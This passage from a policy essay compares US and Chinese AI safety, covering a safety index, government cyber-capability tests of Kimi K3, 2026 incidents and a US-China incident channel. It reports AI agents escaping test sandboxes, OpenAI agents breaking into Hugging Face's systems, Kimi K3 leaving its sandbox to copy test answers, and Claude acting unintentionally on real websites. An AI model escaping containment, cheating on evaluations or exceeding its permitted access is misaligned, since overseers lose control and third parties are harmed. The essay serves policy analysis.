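| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
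| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The five American companies have an average grade of 1.78, and the three Chinese companies 0.74. None of the Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and the experts thought their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiatives. However, xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

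The institute admits that it can't easily tell poor safety from poor disclosure. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The gap between the countries is smallest for current harms, a category that relies heavily on tests of the models themselves. This may mean that disclosure explains part of the gap in other categories, or that China's content rules work.

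The index omits Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that made what many considered China's strongest model of 2026. In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a separate comparison of how models behave as agents. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, did worst. That counts against Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models.

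### How far behind are Chinese models?

In July 2026 two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. Their main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. At the highest level, the model can run the attacker's code on the target machine.

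*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack ability that gives credit for partial progress, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

In a second test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the top American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten tries, so it could already break into a small, badly defended network. The simulation had no active defenders, which made the task easier than a real attack.

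UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare raw capability. The gap in what an ordinary user could get the models to do is probably smaller.

Hacking is also only one skill. When Kimi K3 was released, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) judged that it might rival the best American systems in general performance. UK AISI tested two other Chinese open-weight models and found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk that year, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). The July figures will soon be out of date.

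Drexel and Kelley's reply about copying has some support. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. China has called American accusations of AI theft groundless. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's low hacking scores. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse most hacking requests and so leave little to copy. Stealing a model's parameters would transfer all of its skills, but no Chinese company has been publicly confirmed to have done this to a leading American developer.

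Huawei's Eric Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks debated in America. According to Thorbecke, he said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. His remark supports the objection that China is behind and so less exposed for now, but it also illustrates the haste that Drexel and Kelley feared.

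### What open weights change

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, repair its safeguards or withdraw it, but once the company publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others have downloaded. Users can also train the safeguards away, so Drexel and Kelley's point about stripped safeguards applies even if nobody steals the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects better, because teaching a model what it never learned is harder than training it to stop refusing.

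Open weights also make it less clear what a "Chinese" AI accident would be. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an investment firm's estimate that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. If one of those start-ups caused an accident in London with a Chinese model, British authorities would handle the emergency, so Chinese censorship and frightened local officials would have little effect on whether it grew into a catastrophe. Open weights spread the risks of Chinese development around the world, but they also weaken Drexel and Kelley's argument about escalation.

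Open-weight models can also help with cyber defense. When the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

### The incidents of 2026

That intrusion happened in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test environment (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #79*). In October, Anthropic disclosed in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agency sites. Anthropic and Meta had already reported escapes from tests during the summer. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI also told Australia's parliament that it had added monitoring after a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

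In the best-known Chinese case, the American company Frontier Security reported in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had left its test environment and copied the answers from a public website. Unlike the American models, it did not attack anyone. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) lists it with them under a single description, so a simple count of incidents can be misleading.

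In The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that a freely available model without guardrails was "a very good hacking model". The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) noted that anyone could download Kimi K3, whereas the American models were either unreleased or running with reduced safeguards.

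UK AISI, whose software Frontier Security had used, called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users had to configure the software themselves, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings. Moonshot declined to comment to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？*, 2026). The episode is evidence that Kimi K3 will cheat on a test, but weak evidence that it could defeat a well-built barrier, because the way out was already open.

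### Why the Chinese list is shorter

The public knows about most of the American incidents because companies disclosed them. Suppose both countries had ten similar incidents in a year, and half of the American ones but only a tenth of the Chinese ones became public. The record would contain five American incidents and one Chinese incident. It would look the same if China had had only two incidents and half of them had become public. A short Chinese list could therefore reflect safer practices, weaker models or less disclosure.

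Safer practice is the hardest of these to believe, given the grades in the AI Safety Index, though some evidence supports it. Moonshot wrote in a July technical report that unexpected actions by its agents had repeatedly crashed machines in early experiments, and that it had since isolated the agents more strongly. Moonshot disclosed this voluntarily, so not all Chinese companies stay silent about such incidents.

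Weaker models probably explain part of the difference, at least for intrusions that take real hacking skill, but they don't explain the lack of reports of smaller incidents. In one case Anthropic reported, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Several Chinese models are more capable than that, and Thorbecke writes that Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents. If these companies run agents as freely as American companies do, similar mistakes have very likely happened in China, and either nobody noticed or nobody told the public.

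American disclosure is far from perfect. Philadelphia's police complained that the false tip took two months to detect and report, according to Fortune. But once a case is public, outsiders can demand more information. After the summer's intrusions, 29 members of the House of Representatives pressed OpenAI for an explanation and 22 wrote to Anthropic. Chinese rules require companies to report incidents to the authorities, who can keep the reports secret. Given the history of SARS and the mines, some officials probably would.

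Open weights make up for some of this secrecy. Foreign researchers can test a published Chinese model without permission, as UK AISI and Frontier Security did, but they have no access to models still in development, and OpenAI's agents came from inside the company. If an unreleased model at Moonshot or DeepSeek did something similar, the public would find out only if the company, the government or a victim revealed it.

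## How has the argument been used in US policy, and which policies does it support?

Drexel and Kelley's argument has had little visible effect on US policy. American officials have taken some of the steps they favored, especially limits on advanced chips, but mostly to win a technological competition or to stop hostile use of Chinese models. The argument supports monitoring and narrow cooperation with China at least as well as it supports export controls, and gives little support to racing ahead.

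### What Drexel and Kelley recommended

In Foreign Affairs, Drexel and Kelley urged government and industry to restrict the commercial flow of easily weaponized AI research to China, including through joint ventures and Chinese investment. They wanted American diplomats to promote global safety standards. They also suggested that the United States work with other countries to monitor advanced AI laboratories around the world for safety problems and plan for failures that might spill across borders. They noted that the United States had already monitored Chinese biology laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations for the same reason.

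In an interview with Joe Webster, Drexel doubted that China would follow international norms without solid verification, which might come too late to be useful. He therefore put more weight on monitoring Chinese laboratories and keeping the most dangerous capabilities out of China's reach, and he called the existing chip restrictions a step in that direction. Kelley thought norms were worth having even if China ignored them, because they would give other countries a concrete standard for judging its behavior.

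In November 2023 China attended the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. Henshall and Gordon (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Drexel still considered cooperation unlikely, since the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China" over AI. He said American diplomats were frustrated that China put its rivalry with America ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. But he also thought export controls might help, because if Chinese leaders decided they could not keep pace, they might push for stricter international safety rules to slow the Americans down.

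The 2024 CNAS report added a more defensive recommendation, that the US government should plan for AI catastrophes abroad that might affect the United States and make the country more resilient to them. This is good advice even if China is not the likeliest source of a disaster, because a runaway cyberattack that began in Britain would require much the same preparation as one that began in China.

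### A thin trail in Washington

The Commerce Department imposed the first sweeping chip controls in October 2022, seven months before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have inspired them. A draft rule from January 2024 came closer to the monitoring that Drexel and Kelley wanted. It would have required American cloud companies to notify the government when foreign clients used their computers to train the most powerful models (Kine 2024, *Putin and Xi plot sanction resistance*). But the rule followed from an October 2023 executive order, and no public evidence connects it to the essay.

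In Congress, the case for export controls is usually about competition. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. At a House hearing in June 2025, a member called DeepSeek "a weapon for authoritarian control" and promoted a bill to track where advanced chips end up (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Neither argument depends on Chinese engineers being careless.

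American officials see China's AI industry as a particular source of risk, according to the 2026 article *MAD problem*, but they are worried about misuse, because open-weight models give bad actors easy access to powerful tools. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute also argued that the AI threat comes from Beijing and not from Silicon Valley, but mainly because he thinks the Communist Party wants to spread its totalitarian model.

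No US law or regulation is known to rest on Drexel and Kelley's work, though there is evidence that people have read it. Improve the News' digest *China's CCP Warns of AI Risks* echoes their essay most closely. Under the label "Anti-China narrative", it predicted that low accountability for accidents was likely to produce an AI catastrophe, and it described Chinese regulation in words very close to theirs. In an online discussion, a reader from the effective altruism movement, which takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, recommended the 2024 report's China sections and reported having moved toward their view, but called them relatively hawkish and disclaimed the expertise to endorse them. The Homeland Security Digital Library's summary brought the claim to a more official audience.

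No Chinese official or scholar is known to have answered Drexel and Kelley directly either. The closest thing to a reply is a more general suspicion of Western warnings. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that shared warnings fail to produce cooperation because defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned in 2026 that safety talks could become another attempt to contain Chinese technology, according to a column in Jewish World Review. That suspicion has some basis, since Drexel and Kelley proposed safety standards and limits on China's access to technology in the same paragraph.

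### From accidents to hostile use

CNAS returned to the dangers of Chinese AI in June 2026 with *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), this time with little about accidents. Remler sorts the risks by how they reach the United States. The Chinese Communist Party may use AI directly, for example in weapons, hacking, surveillance and propaganda, or Chinese models may spread so widely that hostile groups can use them and foreign companies come to depend on them. Remler leaves uncontrolled behavior by AI systems mostly to other researchers because it may not be unique to Chinese systems. He discusses it only where something specific to China, such as weak safeguards, makes it worse.

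Drexel and Kelley thought China's political system made accidents more likely. Remler also blames the political system for the most significant risks, but he largely means deliberate harm. If he is right, better Chinese crisis management would do little to reduce the main danger.

The recommendations still overlap with those of 2023. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to run a classified program that attacks such models to find their weaknesses. The Commerce Department had published only three assessments when *Red Lines* came out. Remler also wants monthly meetings with allies about Chinese AI. But he dismisses advocates of cooperation with Beijing on shared risks as "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety for its own ends.

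Remler also complains that researchers and regulators have focused on American developers and so exaggerated the risks of technology built under the rule of law. The next month, OpenAI's agents undermined that complaint when they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Does the argument excuse weaker safety at home?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, object to this style of reasoning. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race with China serves to justify abandoning proven safety methods so that the military and other critical services can adopt AI faster. They cite Drexel and Kelley as one example, but for a November 2023 Politico article about China's plans to build AI for the world, not for "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe".

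The charge would mostly fail against the earlier essay. In it, Drexel and Kelley urged US industry and officials to strengthen their safety work, and none of their recommendations involves faster deployment. The 2024 report supports the charge a little more. Drexel and Withers warned security officials not to let a fixation on worst cases keep them from pioneering an indispensable technology, although they also thought that understanding the risks better would help America avoid accidents.

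The stronger worry is that other people could use the thesis to portray any American delay as a safety risk, on the grounds that Chinese AI is the dangerous kind. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He could have reached that view without Drexel and Kelley's argument, but it is the trade-off that Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

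Their best evidence against the trade-off comes from the Cold War, when American engineers worked out formal limits on nuclear risk during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Drexel and Kelley use Chernobyl to show what a careless rival can do, but Starr's work suggests that having such a rival is no reason to lower one's own standards.

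### Four policies from one premise

If Chinese AI is as prone to accidents as Drexel and Kelley believe, the US government could try to deny China the technology, monitor it, cooperate with it or stay ahead of it. The choice should depend more on the total number of catastrophes than on which country causes the most. The table starts from the harsher of the two invented cases above, in which China has 40 units of exposure, a 2 percent accident rate and a 30 percent chance of escalation, and changes one or two numbers at a time.

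| Scenario (invented figures) | US catastrophes a year | Chinese catastrophes a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Denial cuts China's exposure to 30 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Denial does the same, but haste raises China's accident rate to 3% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Cooperation cuts China's accident rate to 1.5% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Early warnings cut China's chance of escalation to 20% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
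| The US races ahead and raises its own exposure from 100 to 150 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

**Denial** has the advantage that governments can control chips more easily than ideas, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Remler cites an estimate that, without exports of advanced chips, American computing capacity would be more than ten times China's. He also quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, who admitted in early 2026 that the gap with America might be widening. In November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

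But Drexel and Withers wrote that countries that think they are slightly behind take the greatest risks. If so, controls that leave China slightly behind could encourage the recklessness they are supposed to guard against. Controls that leave it far behind might instead make Chinese leaders want safety rules, as Drexel suggested in 2023. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. In the table, a one-quarter cut in exposure no longer reduces the overall risk once China's accident rate rises by a third.

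Denial can also hinder **monitoring**. When a Chinese company trains a model on an American firm's computers, the United States has a chance to notice, which was the point of the 2024 draft rule. The United States loses that chance if the company trains the model at home on Chinese chips. Monitoring works well for open-weight models and poorly for unreleased ones. Spying might reveal some problems inside a company, but a laboratory that suspects spies will probably hide more. Monitoring can prevent harm only if somebody acts on what it finds, so Drexel and Kelley were right to pair it with contingency plans.

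The premise makes **cooperation** more valuable than "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" allowed, because the worse China's safety practices are, the more there is to gain from improving them. American scientists told their Soviet counterparts about technology for preventing unauthorized nuclear launches, even though each country had missiles pointed at the other. Robert Trager of Oxford University made a similar point to Henshall and Gordon, noting that the two superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while their relations were bad.

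The usual objection is that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its promises. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, whereas nobody can easily count algorithms or discover everything a given one can do. This is a serious problem for a treaty limiting what each country may build, but it matters much less for sharing a method of containing agents during tests, because the United States loses little if China ignores the method. The main risk of sharing is that a safety technique might also help China build more capable models, so American experts would have to choose what to share.

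**Staying ahead** of China is the most popular policy in Washington. It can give the leading country better defensive tools and time to be careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. A lead is less useful against accidents. A better American model can't stop a Chinese laboratory from making a mistake, though it might help repair the damage.

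The drawback is greater exposure at home, as the last row of the table shows. Two witnesses at the June 2025 House hearing argued that a lead would not be enough. Clark (2025) told the committee that America had to win the race and also get safety right. Beall (2025) said that the race to superintelligence could not be won, "only survived", and proposed a narrow dialogue with China and perhaps a deal, if the two countries could verify it. A lead makes accidents less likely only if the leader uses some of it to slow down and test.

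Thorbecke argued in October 2026 that American lawmakers could no longer use China as an excuse for inaction, because China already had burdensome AI regulations. This only partly supports her conclusion, since China's binding rules mostly don't concern catastrophic risks. But lawmakers would have good grounds to act even if China had no rules, because the most capable models are American and leaving them unregulated doesn't make Chinese models safer.

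### The AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a policy that bears directly on the thesis. Each country would warn the other of serious AI incidents through a "notification mechanism", which the United States proposed after a two-year halt in official talks about AI safety, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). Bessent pressed for it at meetings with Chinese officials in New York the weekend before Trump and Xi met in Washington.

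An American mistake may have made the idea more urgent. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN story published two days before the New York talks. In the spring, during the conflict with Iran, a US military intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. This was one of the most dangerous known AI accidents involving China, and it happened in the US military. Neither government has linked it to the channel, and Huxiu infers the connection from the dates.

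The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed one for "AI incidents" the next day, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. The governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI in November and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

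Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each country would tell the other. Huxiu added that China had not said who would operate its end of the alert channel, and that Chinese officials did not want the United States alone to define a serious threat. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development, and its staffing and reporting thresholds were not public.

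Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Neither report of the meeting gives an opening date for the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

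A warning line is a good test of Drexel and Kelley's claim that the Chinese state conceals emergencies, because it works only if officials pass on bad news early. After an accident in China, the company or local official who discovers the problem must report it to Beijing, and Beijing must then choose to tell Washington. Drexel and Kelley expect trouble at both steps. If the local report never arrives, China's leaders can't warn Washington, even if they intend to use the line honestly.

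Thorbecke cites a discouraging precedent from the 2023 spy balloon crisis, when the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts through a crisis line and they declined the call. This is good evidence that China may refuse to talk when relations are bad, but weaker evidence that it would conceal an accident, because the Americans already knew about the balloon. China's prompt report of the H7N9 bird flu to the World Health Organization in 2013 is a better precedent for an accident that outsiders have not yet noticed, and it suggests that China might disclose one.

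Thorbecke also objects that such a line is used only after something has gone wrong, and would prefer that companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. The line could still limit the damage from an accident if the warning came early enough to disconnect systems or contain an outbreak.

A lack of calls on the line would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that nothing had happened or that somebody was hiding an accident. The most informative case would be a Chinese accident that outsiders later discovered, because investigators could then compare the date Chinese officials learned of it with the date, if any, they called. Chinese investigators could apply the same test to the United States, where the press made the cargo-ship error public months later.
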